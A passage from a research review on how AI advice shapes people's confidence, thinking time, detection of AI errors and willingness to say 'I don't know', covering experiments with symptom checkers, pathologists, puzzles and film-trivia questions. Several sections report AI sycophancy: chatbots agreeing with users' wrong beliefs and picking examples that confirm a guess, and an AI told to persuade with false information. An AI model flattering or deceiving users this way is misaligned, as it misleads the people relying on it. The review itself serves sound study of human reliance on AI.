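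Overall, confidence in the label rose from 5.29 to 5.75. The rise was almost identical when GPT-4o's label matched the publisher's usual political classification (0.46) and when it didn't (0.45). People's own labels matched the publisher's classification 47% of the time both before and after they saw the AI's label. Political slant has no certain right answer, but by this measure people became more confident without becoming more accurate. Everyone in the study saw an AI label, though, so some of the rise may have come from reading the excerpt a second time.

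In a 2025 study by von Zahn and colleagues, cited by Fernandes and colleagues, explanations that faithfully described how a prediction model worked could improve people's metacognition, especially when they showed that the model's logic differed from the person's own. A chatbot's reasoning trace may not give the same benefit, because it doesn't always reflect how the model reached its answer.

### When the AI agrees

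Agreement with the AI is the best of the four reasons to become more confident, because a second opinion is evidence. In the news study, GPT-4o's label matched the person's first choice 61% of the time. The average rise in confidence includes both those cases and the ones where the AI disagreed, so it doesn't show how much agreement contributed.

How much agreement should matter depends on how often the person and the AI are right. In the income task, people were right about 64% of the time and the AI 80%. If their mistakes were unrelated, then in 100 questions with two possible answers, both would be right on about 51 and both wrong on about seven. They would therefore agree on about 58 questions, and the shared answer would be right on 88% of those. A person who was 64% sure should therefore become 88% sure when the AI agrees, and only about 31% sure of their own answer when it disagrees.

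Agreement is worth less if the person and the AI tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose the person is right on 64 of 100 questions and the AI on 80, but the AI gives the same wrong answer on half of the 36 questions the person gets wrong. They agree on 80 questions, and the shared answer is right on 62 of those, or about 78%. Shared mistakes like these could come from a popular misconception that also appears in the text a chatbot learned from. If the person has already told the chatbot their answer and it would have agreed with anything, its agreement is no evidence, and they should remain 64% sure.

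## Do people think for less time and revise less when the AI agrees with them?

Two experiments recorded people's own answers before showing them the AI's. When the AI agreed with them, people took roughly half as long to give their final answer and almost never changed their original one. This is the most direct evidence so far that higher confidence shortens thinking about AI answers. But agreement both raises people's confidence and leaves them with no other answer to consider, and nobody has yet separated the two effects.

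### A symptom checker that agreed or disagreed on cue

Röthlingshöfer, Löffler and colleagues (2026), in *What's the Difference?*, had 81 people diagnose imaginary patients with a symptom checker, a tool that suggests illnesses to match a set of symptoms. Each person worked through eight cases, which went like this:

1. The person reads a short description of a patient and picks the likeliest of three diagnoses.
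2. They rate their confidence in that diagnosis from 1 to 7.
3. They hear a recommendation of two or three sentences, which names a diagnosis and relates it to the symptoms.
4. The three diagnoses reappear. The person picks again and gives a new confidence rating.

The researchers had written all the recommendations in advance. For each person, software randomly chose four cases in which the recording would confirm the person's choice and four in which it would name something else. Half of the recordings used a human-like voice and half a mechanical one, because the study's main purpose was to compare voices. The voice made no detectable difference to any of the results.

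| | AI confirmed | AI contradicted |
|---|---|---|
| Changed their diagnosis | 1.2% | 45.7% |
| Mean time for final decision | 2.7 s | 6.0 s |
| Confidence before the advice (1–7) | 4.46 | 4.42 |
| Confidence after the final decision (1–7) | 5.42 | 4.34 |

The mean times somewhat exaggerate the difference. People took part unsupervised, and seven of the 648 final decisions took more than 30 seconds, probably because people had looked away. The longest took 172 seconds, enough to add half a second to the average of 324 decisions. A statistical model better suited to such uneven times still estimated 2.6 seconds after agreement and 4.7 after contradiction, so a few distractions can't explain the gap.

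Timing started when the three diagnoses reappeared, after the recording ended. People could think while they listened, so the measured times cover only the last part of their thinking.

People's confidence rose by almost a full point on average when the AI agreed with their diagnosis and hardly changed when it contradicted them. The average change after contradiction was small because two opposite changes partly cancelled out. In the 176 cases where people kept their diagnosis, their confidence fell by 0.36 points. In the 148 cases where they switched, they were 0.24 points more confident in the new diagnosis than they had been in the old one.

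Röthlingshöfer and colleagues take this pattern as a sign of confirmation bias, the tendency to give more weight to information that supports what one already believes. But an unbiased person could produce much the same pattern. Suppose someone is 55% sure of diagnosis A, gives B and C 22.5% each, and believes that the symptom checker is right 70% of the time and otherwise names either wrong diagnosis equally often. If it names A, they should become 85% sure of A. If it names B, they should drop to 30% for A and rise to 58% for B, so they should switch to B and report almost the same confidence as before. It is harder to explain this way why some people kept their diagnosis when the symptom checker disagreed, although they may have been surer to begin with or trusted it less.

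### Did confidence do the work?

Software decided at random when the recording would agree, so the experiment shows that agreement led to quicker final decisions. But people gave their second confidence rating only after making the final decision, so it's unclear whether they decided quickly because they felt sure. Some may have chosen quickly for another reason and felt sure afterwards.

People who were contradicted also had more to think about, because they heard an argument for a different diagnosis and had to weigh it against their own. People who heard an agreeing recommendation only had to press the same option again. Those who were contradicted could therefore need more time even if both groups were equally confident.

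The 1.2% figure for changes of mind is also weak evidence about confidence, because someone who has heard only support for their diagnosis has no reason to switch, however unsure they were at the start.

The experiment also can't show whether people missed mistakes when they decided quickly. The researchers, who aren't doctors, wrote the cases from a public dataset of symptoms and didn't score the diagnoses as correct or incorrect.

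*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) includes an analysis of only the cases where the AI disagreed with the person, which helps show whether confidence matters apart from agreement. The analysis covers 206 answers to visual reasoning puzzles by 27 people. They adopted the AI's answer 82% of the time when they had given their first answer the lowest of five confidence ratings, and 36% of the time when they had given it the highest. The relationship between confidence and adopting the AI's answer held after the analysis controlled for whether the person and the AI were right.

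This suggests that confidence has its own effect on whether people revise. However, the sample was small, and the researchers didn't manipulate confidence or plan the analysis in advance. The analysis also didn't cover how long people spent thinking.

### Predicting who will drop out

In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025) found nearly the same pattern as the symptom-checker experiment while studying something else. They had 283 people predict whether each of 15 university students would graduate or drop out, using information such as grades, debts and family background. People made a choice, saw the AI's prediction and chose again. When the AI agreed with them, they spent 54% as long on the second choice as when it disagreed. They changed their choice in 0.7% of the cases where it agreed and 42.9% of those where it disagreed.

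The researchers didn't control when the AI would agree, so part of the difference could come from easy cases, on which people and the AI both tend to be right. Their analysis of decision times accounted for differences between cases, which reduces this problem. The symptom-checker experiment avoids the problem by randomising agreement, but it lacked the right answers that the dropout experiment had.

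People's final choices were right 75% of the time when they took under two seconds and 67% of the time when they took over 20 seconds, presumably because they spent longer on harder cases.

Spillner and colleagues also hid an instruction in one of the AI's explanations, telling people to pick the wrong option. About 87% of those who saw this explanation missed the instruction. The AI had agreed with all of them on that case, and the researchers suggest that people don't read an explanation closely when it supports what they already think. But none of the explanations that disagreed with people contained a hidden instruction, so nobody knows how many would have missed it there.

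One result from Spillner and colleagues doesn't fit the confidence account. When the AI disagreed, people were less likely to switch if they had taken longer over their first choice. But in the experiments on reasoning, slow answers felt less right and people changed them more often. Spillner and colleagues suggest that people become attached to a choice they have worked on.

Not every study finds that agreement saves time. In the clinical task of *Fool Me Once?* (2024), people took about as long when they agreed with the AI as when they disagreed. They took between 36 and 43 seconds per case, depending on the type of explanation. But timing began when the case appeared, so it included the time spent examining the case, and a saving of two or three seconds at the end would be hard to detect.

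Experts may also revise much less than laypeople when an AI disagrees. In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) had eight veterinary radiologists make provisional diagnoses from X-rays before seeing an AI's. The radiologists changed only 70 of 10,560 findings, and they revised about 5% of the findings on which the AI disagreed with them. The AI was more accurate than the radiologists by most measures, so they probably revised too seldom.

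### What people do in the seconds after the advice

Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid (2026), in *Learning from an Unknown DGP*, collected far more data on what people do after receiving AI advice. (DGP means "data-generating process", here the hidden workings of the AI.) They showed 377 people 160 photographs of faces and asked them to set a slider to the probability that each person was over 21. They then showed the AI's prediction of whether the person was more likely over or under 21, and people could move the slider before submitting a final answer. People left the slider unchanged 78.6% of the time.

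People tended to take longer when the AI contradicted them. When it confirmed an extreme belief and they didn't move the slider, they submitted after a median of two seconds, so they probably took in the advice but did little more. In general, the longer people spent after the advice, the more likely they were to change their belief and the further they moved it. The time they spent on their first estimate did not, by itself, predict whether they changed it.

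Kovach and colleagues warn against concluding that the extra time caused people to change their estimates. A person who has decided to change their estimate needs time to work out where to put the slider and drag it there, so the change may account for the longer response. The symptom-checker experiment has a milder version of this problem, since people who switched had to find and press a different option.

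When the AI disagreed with them, people with the most extreme estimates changed them the most, which complicates the idea that confident people hold on to their answers. Among people who had put the chance that someone was over 21 at 10% or less, the average estimate rose from 2.5% to 31.8%. Those who had started within ten points of 50%, on the opposite side from the AI, moved only about eight points. However, the people with the most extreme estimates also had the most room to move.

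This is compatible with the puzzle study, in which confident people seldom adopted the AI's answer. Someone whose estimate goes from 2.5% to 31.8% has changed it a lot but still thinks the person in the photograph is probably under 21. Participants who said they were more confident in their own estimates also gave the AI's advice less weight.

### When an AI repeats an expert's mistake

Agreement is most dangerous when the person and the AI are both wrong. Rosbach, Kießig and colleagues (2024) call this false confirmation in *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right*. They studied it with 28 pathology experts, most of whom had at least ten years' experience. The experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images of tissue. At least two weeks later, they repeated the task with the same images and an AI's estimate on the screen. In each round, they had a ten-second countdown for half of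 the images.

The researchers then examined final estimates that were wrong by more than five percentage points. In 78 cases, the AI's figure was within 15 points of the expert's original estimate and wrong in the same direction. In 139 others, the AI's figure was further from the original estimate. The table shows how much weight the experts gave each figure in their final estimates, according to a statistical model.

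| | AI repeated the mistake | AI's figure was further away |
|---|---|---|
| Weight on the AI's figure | 0.60 | 0.43 |
| Weight on the expert's original estimate | 0.25 | 0.47 |
| Confidence in the final estimate (1–5) | 3.87 | 3.24 |

The experts seem to have relied more on the AI, and felt more confident, when it repeated their mistake. But the weights used to measure their reliance are imprecise when the AI's figure is close to the expert's, because very different weights then produce nearly the same final estimate. The researchers also selected cases by whether the final estimate was wrong, and applied stricter conditions to the false-confirmation cases. And after two weeks, few experts would have remembered their original figures, so they may not have known that the AI was agreeing with them.

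Rosbach and colleagues also describe a study by Rosenbacke in which doctors used an AI to assess the risk of recurring ear infections. When the AI confirmed a wrong diagnosis, almost none of the doctors changed it, and these cases made up two-thirds of all errors. Rechecking only when the AI disagreed would not have caught any of these errors.

When the countdown put experts under time pressure, it mattered less whether the AI's figure was close to their own. Each extra point between an expert's original estimate and the AI's figure left the final estimate 0.65 points further from the AI's without the countdown, and 0.56 points further with it. Rosbach's team had expected the countdown to make false confirmation worse, because people in a hurry tend to fall back on what they already believe.

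Under time pressure, whether the AI matched the experts' own view made less difference, apparently because they followed it more in general rather than because they became more careful. On average they moved 55% of the way from their original estimate to the AI's figure, compared with 49% without time pressure. Some of that extra movement could be noise, because hurried estimates vary more and no group made its second estimates without the AI.

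The experts' confidence was practically the same with the countdown (3.63) as without it (3.65), so if the increase in reliance was real, greater confidence can't have caused it. The experts may have had too little time to do anything else. *Deciding Fast and Slow* (Rastogi, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) also varied how long people had for each decision. According to Röthlingshöfer and colleagues, people in that study disagreed with the AI's wrong predictions more often when they had 25 seconds than when they had ten.

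### When is agreement evidence?

If agreement with an AI is good evidence, people are right to stop sooner when they get it. Its value depends on how much more often the AI agrees with right answers than with wrong ones. Bayes' rule puts this in terms of odds, where a 60% chance of being right is the same as odds of 1.5 to 1:

odds after agreement = odds before × (chance of agreement if the person is right ÷ chance of agreement if the person is wrong)

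A person who is 60% sure of one of three diagnoses might consult an AI that is right 80% of the time. If their mistakes are unrelated, the AI agrees with 80% of the person's correct diagnoses but only 10% of the wrong ones, because to agree with a wrong one it has to be wrong itself and pick the same one of the two wrong diagnoses. Agreement therefore multiplies the odds that the person is right by eight.

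As with the income questions, agreement is weaker evidence when the person and the AI tend to make the same mistakes. If the same symptoms often mislead both of them, the AI might agree with 40% of the wrong diagnoses, and agreement would only double the odds that the diagnosis is right.

| | Agrees when the person is right | Agrees when the person is wrong | Confidence should go from 60% to |
|---|---|---|---|
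| Unrelated mistakes | 80% | 10% | 92% |
| Shared mistakes | 80% | 40% | 75% |
| AI that always agrees | 100% | 100% | 60% |

If checking is worthwhile whenever the chance of error is above 20%, this person can skip the check when the mistakes are unrelated but should check in the other two cases.

In the experiment with faces, agreement between a person and the AI was good evidence that both were right. People's first estimates fell on the correct side of 50% about 62% of the time, the AI was right 76% of the time, and the two agreed on 62.5% of the photographs. These figures imply that they were right roughly 80% of the time when they agreed. If their mistakes had been unrelated, that figure would have been 84%, so their errors overlapped a little, perhaps because a face that looks old for its age can mislead both. In the symptom-checker experiment, agreement was worthless as evidence because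 the software was set to agree before the person chose, but participants had no way of knowing that.

Chatbots can come close to this last case, because they tend to go along with what a user has said. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) summarises tests from 2025 in which models from seven families agreed with a user's wrong belief 64% of the time on average. Even if those models had agreed with every right belief, a person who was 60% confident should have become only about 70% confident when a model agreed. Newer models may agree less readily.

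Batista and Griffiths also show how a chatbot can mislead people without telling them anything false. They gave 557 people the sequence 2-4-6 and asked them to work out the rule behind it, which was that all three numbers were even. Over three rounds, people guessed the rule, rated their confidence and received another sequence from a chatbot. Someone who guesses "numbers that go up by two" and then sees 8-10-12 will feel surer, although that sequence fits the true rule just as well. If the chatbot chooses examples to fit the guess, a person who takes them for a fair sample will grow more and more certain of that guess, however carefully they reason.

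Among people whose chatbot had no special instructions about which sequences to choose, 5.9% found the rule, compared with 29.5% of those who received even numbers picked without regard to their guess. This chatbot also raised people's confidence about as much as one told to be agreeable.

Agreement between several AIs can be very good evidence that an answer is right. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), teams answered questions with the help of two AI agents. The agents agreed with each other in 55% of the cases analysed, and in all of those cases the team's final answer was right. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) found that people became more confident when a panel of AIs was unanimous and less confident when it was divided. But AIs that learned from much the same text may share mistakes, which would make their agreement weaker evidence than agreement between the same number of independent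 AIs.

### How to separate confidence from agreement

An experiment could separate the two by combining false scores, like those of Van Marcke and colleagues, with an AI whose response varies independently:

1. The scores lead a random half of the people to believe they are good at the task and the rest to believe they are bad at it.
2. Each person answers a reasoning problem that has at least three options and a known right answer, and rates their confidence.
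3. The AI, at random, agrees, argues for a different answer, or expresses doubt without naming an alternative. Its messages are equally long and give no confidence level, since Li and colleagues found that people's confidence in a final answer moves towards the AI's.
4. On half of the problems, people rate their confidence in their first answer again before they continue. The other half show whether the extra rating itself changes how long they think.
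5. People take as long as they like and then type their final answer in full, so that keeping an answer takes as much effort as changing it.

If confidence itself shortens thinking, people who believe they are good at the task should spend less time on it than people who don't, even when the AI agrees with both groups. If considering a rival answer takes up the time, people should think for much longer when the AI argues for a different answer than when it only expresses doubt, even if both messages lower their confidence equally. Both explanations could be true. Because the problems have right answers, the researchers could also check whether people who stopped early missed more mistakes.

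The experiment would need many participants. Van Marcke's false scores changed confidence less than the agreeing symptom checker did, so any effect of such scores on thinking time would probably be smaller too. A sample of 81 people might be too few to detect it.

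## Do people notice when the AI is wrong, and do they still admit that they do not know?

People miss many AI mistakes that they would have avoided working alone, and they almost stop saying "I don't know" once an AI offers an answer. Two sets of experiments from 2026 support this. In both, researchers arranged for the AI to be wrong and compared people who had it with people who didn't. Neither paper reports how long people thought before accepting an answer, so we can only infer that they missed the mistakes because they thought less.

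### A chatbot that is wrong half the time

Shaw and Nave paired their seven puzzles with a chatbot, ChatGPT running GPT-4o. When people asked it about a puzzle, at random, it gave the right answer about half the time and the tempting wrong answer otherwise. Both came with a short explanation. In the first experiment, 121 people worked alone and 238 could use the chatbot.

| | Working alone | Chatbot right | Chatbot wrong |
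|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzles solved | 45.8% | 71.0% | 31.5% |
| Puzzles on which people consulted it | – | 54.4% | 52.8% |
| Followed its answer after consulting it | – | 92.7% | 79.8% |

The first row covers every puzzle, including those on which people never opened the chat.

People noticed some of the AI's mistakes. They rejected 20.2% of the wrong answers and 7.3% of the right ones. Someone who couldn't tell the two apart would reject both equally often.

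The 79.8% figure overstates the chatbot's influence because its wrong answers were the ones people tend to give anyway. Someone who would have written "100 minutes" alone counts as having followed faulty advice if the chatbot gives the same answer. Comparing accuracy with that of people working alone gives a better estimate. Accuracy was 14.3 points lower when the chatbot was wrong, and people consulted it on 52.8% of those puzzles. If the chatbot affected only the puzzles on which people consulted it, it turned about 27 in every 100 of them from right to wrong (14.3 ÷ 0.528). On roughly 53 others in every 100, people accepted its wrong answer but would have got the puzzle wrong without it.

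These puzzles can also create the kind of false confirmation that seems to have misled the pathologists. If a person first thinks of the wrong answer, "100 minutes", the chatbot's wrong answer matches their own, while its correct answer contradicts it. Shaw and Nave didn't record first answers, so nobody knows how often people accepted a wrong answer because it matched their own.

People's confidence was a poor guide to the chatbot's mistakes. In the first experiment, confidence rose 12 points, from 65% to 77%, about twice as much as accuracy, which rose from 46% to about 51%. Accuracy rose because the chatbot's right answers helped more than its wrong ones hurt. Among people with the chatbot, confidence fell by only about one point for each extra puzzle the chatbot got wrong, too little to distinguish from no fall.

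The puzzle-by-puzzle confidence ratings in the third experiment show the same pattern. People solved 74.4% of the puzzles when the chatbot was right and 37.7% when it was wrong, yet their confidence was almost the same either way. Confidence was still somewhat related to accuracy, as ten extra points went with 22% higher odds of being right. But someone who rechecked only the answers that felt doubtful would have missed most of the errors the chatbot introduced.

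### What counts as surrender?

Shaw and Nave explain their results with Tri-System Theory, which adds System 3, the reasoning an AI does outside the brain, to the familiar fast System 1 and slow System 2. People can use System 3 in several ways. In cognitive offloading, they hand over part of a task but keep reasoning about the whole, as an accountant does with a calculator. In cognitive surrender, they think about the problem briefly, if at all, and then adopt the AI's answer without evaluating it. In autopilot, they send the question straight to the AI without thinking about it themselves.

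Shaw and Nave suggest that fluent, confident answers make people think less scrutiny is necessary and weaken the doubt that would normally make them deliberate. This proposed cause is close to the second link in the chain from confidence to error.

Their experiments, however, identified surrender from the answers people gave. When someone consulted the chatbot and its answer was wrong, the case counted as surrender if they gave that answer and as offloading if they rejected it and solved the puzzle. Across all three experiments, with 1,372 people and 9,593 answers, surrender made up 73.2% of these cases and offloading 19.7%. In the remaining 7.1%, people rejected the chatbot's answer but gave a different wrong one.

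This classification can mislabel what people did. Someone who read the explanation twice, tried the arithmetic and made the same mistake as the AI would count as having surrendered. Someone who solved the puzzle themselves and then opened the chat out of curiosity would count as having offloaded it.

### Time limits, rewards and feedback

In the second experiment, 228 of the 485 people had a 30-second limit for each puzzle, which was meant to make them less careful. In the third, 238 of the 450 people earned 20 cents and an entry in a $20 lottery for each right answer, and learned after every puzzle whether they had been right. This was meant to make them more careful.

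| | Followed right answers | Followed wrong answers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1 | 92.7% | 79.8% | 12.9 |
| Experiment 2, no time limit | 80.3% | 74.6% | 5.7 |
| Experiment 2, 30 seconds | 67.4% | 72.3% | −4.9 |
| Experiment 3, no rewards or feedback | 87.6% | 80.0% | 7.6 |
| Experiment 3, rewards and feedback | 92.2% | 57.7% | 34.5 |

The last column shows how well people separated good advice from bad.

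Among people who consulted the chatbot at least twice, the time limit made them catch fewer of its mistakes, as expected if less deliberation lets errors through. They solved 20.4% of the puzzles on which the chatbot was wrong when they had no limit, and 12.1% when they had 30 seconds. But accuracy fell about as much when the chatbot was right (from 80.0% to 71.3%) and more when people worked alone (from 46.9% to 32.6%), and the limit didn't make people follow wrong answers more often. It seems to have made the puzzles harder in general, without making people especially likely to believe the chatbot. Some of the drop may also have occurred because late answers counted as wrong and typing a question used up part of the 30 seconds.

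Rewards and feedback had a larger effect. People rejected 42.3% of the chatbot's wrong answers, up from 20.0%, and followed slightly more of its right ones. This means they were better at telling right answers from wrong ones, not just more suspicious overall.

People given rewards and feedback still did much worse when the chatbot was wrong than they did alone. They solved 64.2% of puzzles alone and 45.5% with a wrong chatbot, a gap of 18.7 points. Without rewards and feedback, people solved 42.4% alone and 30.7% with a wrong chatbot, a gap of 11.7 points. Each person did only one puzzle alone, so these gaps are rough, and the difference between them could be due to chance. But the results give no sign that rewards and feedback protected people from the chatbot in particular. People got better at the puzzles, and part of that improvement was that they rejected the chatbot's advice more often.

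The same people got both the money and the feedback, so the third experiment can't show which mattered more. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) varied feedback. Students answered 30 two-option questions, mostly on physics, probability and logic, and then discussed five of them with an AI that argued for an assigned answer. On the first four, the AI was always right, right half the time or always wrong. On the fifth, it always disagreed with the student.

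When people in the study learned the correct answer after each discussion, they came to trust a reliable AI more than an unreliable one. They sided with the AI 67% of the time if it had always been right and 21% if it had always been wrong. Without this feedback, people sided with the always-right AI 38% of the time and the always-wrong AI 48% of the time, so they had learned nothing useful about which AI to trust.

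However, feedback did not always stop people from following the AI. In the first experiment, 123 students saw the AI get the first four questions wrong. On the fifth, which they had felt very unsure about, 61% still adopted its answer.

These discussions also show why people may need more than time to notice a mistake. The discussions lasted 1.2 minutes on average, and students could ask anything. On the fifth question, the AI persuaded students about as often with a false answer (82%) as with a true one (76%), and accuracy went from 51% before the discussion to 47% after. Average confidence on these questions rose from 21% to 76%. Some of that rise would have happened anyway, because the researchers had picked questions on which each student's first confidence rating was unusually low. Unlike an ordinary chatbot, the AI also had instructions to persuade as effectively as it could, using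 false information if necessary.

### Did people think less?

Shaw and Nave planned to analyse response times but report none in their results sections. Total time would be hard to interpret, because a person who opens the chat, types a question and reads the reply may take longer than someone who solves the puzzle unaided, and still not check the answer. The useful measure would be the rethinking time, between the chatbot's answer appearing and the person submitting their own.

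Measuring time can miss changes in effort. In *Cognitive offloading and the speedup illusion in human-AI interaction* (2026), people with an AI reported less mental workload on 15 tasks, but completion times differed reliably on only three. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) found that students spent less time on mathematics problems when they had generative AI, and retained less. The paper interprets this as cognitive surrender on a large scale. But study time includes working out the answer as well as checking it, so it could fall even if students checked as carefully as before.

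Differences between people provide indirect evidence that thinking helps them reject wrong AI answers. In Shaw and Nave's pooled data, people who enjoy effortful thinking were more likely to reject a wrong answer and solve the puzzle, as were people who scored higher on a short intelligence test. People who trusted AI more were more likely to accept its answers. But more able people may have known the solution without thinking for longer. Participants also filled in the trust questionnaire after the puzzles, so using the chatbot could have affected how much they said they trusted it.

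The third experiment gives some support to the idea that people take the chatbot's answers to save effort and feel sure of them only afterwards. With rewards and feedback, people rejected wrong answers twice as often, yet their confidence hardly changed. If people check only when they feel less sure, their confidence should have dropped. But they rated their confidence after submitting an answer, and someone who has just found and corrected a mistake may well feel sure again. Asking people to rate their confidence after they see the chatbot's answer but before they give their own would help to settle this.

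### Saying "I don't know"

Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) ran five experiments with 3,132 people, reported in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*. Their main measure was how often people declined to answer. Shaw and Nave didn't measure this, and all of their puzzles asked for an answer.

Each person answered six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham* or the kind of animal on the bow of the pirates' ship in *Asterix and Obelix*. Text on the internet rarely mentions such details, so language models tend to invent them. The researchers used Step 3.5 Flash, a model that got these questions wrong almost every time. People could write "I don't know" or leave the box empty.

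In the first experiment, people without the AI declined to answer 36% of the questions, and people who could consult it declined 6%. The live model had failed to reply to about a tenth of the requests, so the researchers ran the experiment again with recorded answers. This time, people declined 44% of the questions without the AI and 3% when they could consult it.

The third experiment also asked people how confident they were in each answer, from 0 to 100. The average was 29.6 without the AI and 75.9 with it. More people declined to answer without the AI, and they presumably gave very low ratings, but that can explain only a small part of the gap. Even if they rated every "I don't know" at zero, the average for the remaining answers would be about 36.

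Marcoccia and colleagues suggest that a fluent answer lowers the threshold at which people decide that they know enough to answer. The results fit equally well with the explanation that the AI may have raised people's confidence above a threshold that had not changed. In that case, people still acted sensibly on their confidence, and only the confidence was wrong. The two explanations make different predictions about doubtful answers. If the threshold fell, people with the AI should have submitted answers at a confidence of, say, 20, while people without it declined to answer when they were equally unsure.

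Asking people to rate their confidence may have changed how often they declined to answer. Without the AI, they declined only 17% of the questions in this experiment, far fewer than in the first two. The researchers suspected that the rating encouraged guessing, and left it out of the last two experiments.

### Stakes and unrequested answers

The last three experiments also tested whether money would get people to say "I don't know" again. Half of the people gained ten cents for a right answer, lost ten for a wrong one and got nothing for declining to answer. In the fourth experiment, a reminder of these terms appeared with every question. The fifth was the same except that the AI's answer appeared automatically, as it does above the results in many search engines.

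| | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Experiment 4: AI on request** | | | |
| No AI, no stakes | 27.8% | 40.5% | 31.7% |
| AI, no stakes | 10.5% | 87.8% | 1.7% |
| No AI, stakes | 26.9% | 32.4% | 40.7% |
| AI, stakes | 16.0% | 76.2% | 7.8% |
| **Experiment 5: AI shown automatically** | | | |
| No AI, no stakes | 27.1% | 38.4% | 34.5% |
| AI, no stakes | 7.2% | 91.6% | 1.2% |
| No AI, stakes | 27.1% | 33.6% | 39.3% |
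| AI, stakes | 14.3% | 78.6% | 7.1% |

Putting money at stake made people with the AI somewhat more willing to decline to answer, but they still declined far less often than people without it. At the rates in the fourth experiment, a person with the AI would lose about 36 cents over the six questions, while a person without it would lose about three cents. The basic payment for taking part was 30 pence.

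Marcoccia and colleagues predicted that the AI would weaken the effect of stakes on whether people declined to answer, but none of the three experiments showed this. When the stakes had an effect, it was about as large in percentage points with the AI as without it.

The stakes also made people rely on the AI a little less. In the fourth experiment, they asked for its advice on 4.5 of the six questions, compared with 5.3 when no money was at stake. In the fifth, they couldn't avoid seeing the advice, yet the share of right answers still doubled, so they must have rejected it more often. Shaw and Nave produced a larger change with rewards and feedback together, which fits the idea that feedback caused much of that change. But the questions were so different that the comparison is only suggestive.

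In the fifth experiment, unrequested advice had practically the same effect as advice people asked for. The drop in "I don't know" answers is therefore unlikely to have happened because people were more willing to accept advice they had made the effort to get.

In the fourth experiment, without stakes, right answers fell from 27.8% to 10.5% with the AI, so people must have given up some answers that they would have got right alone, as well as using the AI to fill in blanks. Their accuracy with the AI was close to the roughly 11% that someone could have scored by copying every answer, since two of the 18 recorded answers (a green turtle and a mostly white uniform) match answers that the researchers listed as acceptable.

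How much knowledge people gave up is less certain, because vague guesses could count as correct. "A car" was an acceptable answer to what vehicle a character drives, and "a cat" to what pet another character owns. Someone who would have guessed "a car" without the AI might write "a Fiat 500" after reading its answer. They would go from right to wrong without giving up anything they knew.

These experiments also provide little evidence about whether longer thought would have helped, because someone who hasn't seen the film can't work out a turtle's colour by thinking. They can only look it up or admit that they don't know, and the researchers didn't record whether anyone looked it up.

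### Was it reasonable to believe the AI?

Relying on the AI could have been sensible even though it was nearly always wrong, because that depends on what people had reason to believe, and nobody had told them it was unreliable. Marcoccia and colleagues disagree, arguing that the AI's error rate rules out sensible reliance on a good tool. When the researchers put the same questions to GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, all three failed on the hardest one but were often right on the others. A person used to chatbots like these could reasonably expect a right answer more than half the time, which is enough to make answering worthwhile when a right answer gains as much as a wrong one loses. Marcoccia and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has tested whether "I don't know" answers disappear to the same degree when the AI is usually right.

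The same objection applies to the puzzles. Shaw and Nave accept that surrender can be sensible, and their figures support this. A right answer from the chatbot raised accuracy by 25.2 percentage points, and a wrong one lowered it by 14.3. If people kept using the chatbot in the same way, it would have to be wrong on more than about 64% of the puzzles before they did better without it. If it were wrong on 5%, they would solve about 69% of the puzzles, compared with 46% alone.

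An AI may do people much less harm when its mistakes are natural rather than planted. In *AI, Take the Wheel*, quiz teams that had started with a right answer gave it up on an AI's advice only 1.7% of the time. They more often made the opposite mistake, missing 3.9% of their chances to benefit from its help. The 1.7% isn't directly comparable with Shaw and Nave's figures, because it also includes questions the AI got right, where it couldn't have misled anyone. Still, the result suggests that studies with planted errors show how people respond to a mistake, but not how often mistakes do harm in ordinary use.

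The film questions show why that response still matters. People had no way to know, from the model's answers or anything else, that they had moved from a subject chatbots handle well to one where this model almost always failed.

### Would a confident person have the same effect?

*Before You Think* (Bergamaschi Ganapini, Chiriatti and colleagues, 2026) objects that cognitive surrender is a new name for what philosophers call epistemic deference. People accept a doctor's diagnosis without following the reasoning, and take a colleague's recommendation because the colleague sounds sure. The paper argues that Shaw and Nave's participants would probably have followed the same wrong answers just as readily, and felt just as sure, if a confident human adviser had given them. An AI may be faster and easier to reach, but the paper argues that this doesn't call for a third system of thought.

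Bergamaschi Ganapini and colleagues, who defend a rival theory they call System 0, didn't test their prediction. The fourth experiment by Jones and colleagues comes closer to a test. People sided with an AI adviser 83% of the time and with a human one 65% of the time. They deferred to both more often than not, which supports the objection, but they deferred to the AI clearly more often. The human advisers were other participants, not experts, and some argued badly even when they were right. The gap may therefore reflect how well the AI argued, and people might have sided with a doctor or an engineer as often as with the AI.

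In The Capitol Forum's *Transcript of Conference Call on "Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial"* (2026), Nave and Shaw say that deferring to an AI differs from deferring to an expert mainly in effort. An AI is available at any hour and covers almost every subject, so people can defer to it far more often than to any expert. This is a good reason to expect more deference in daily life, but it can't explain why people accept a particular wrong answer once they have read it. Researchers could test whether the source matters at that point by showing everyone the same wrong answers and explanations, and varying only whether people believe that a chatbot or an expert wrote them.

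## Does confidence in the AI work like confidence in oneself, and what changes with regular use?

People who trust an AI with a task tend to check its work less, whereas people who trust their own skill often check more because they expect to find any mistakes. People who are confident in their own skill may also do without the AI or approve its answer after a quick look. There is less evidence about regular use, but it suggests that people's judgments move closer to the AI's and that they supervise it differently. Experiments also suggest that even a short session with an AI can make people less willing to persist without it.

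### Why the two can push in opposite directions

Confidence in the AI and confidence in oneself affect different terms in the rule for when a check is worth making (p × d × L > c). Someone who trusts the AI thinks an error is unlikely (low p). Someone who trusts their own ability to evaluate the output expects to catch an error if there is one (high d), and may also expect the check to take less time.

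Suppose two managers both believe that an AI gets 5% of its draft orders wrong. As before, a wrong order costs $500 and a check costs $10. The first manager thinks she would catch 60% of the errors, so she expects each check to save $15 on average and checks the orders. The second thinks he would catch only 30%, so he expects each check to save $7.50 and skips them. They trust the AI equally, but the second manager checks less because he has less confidence in himself.

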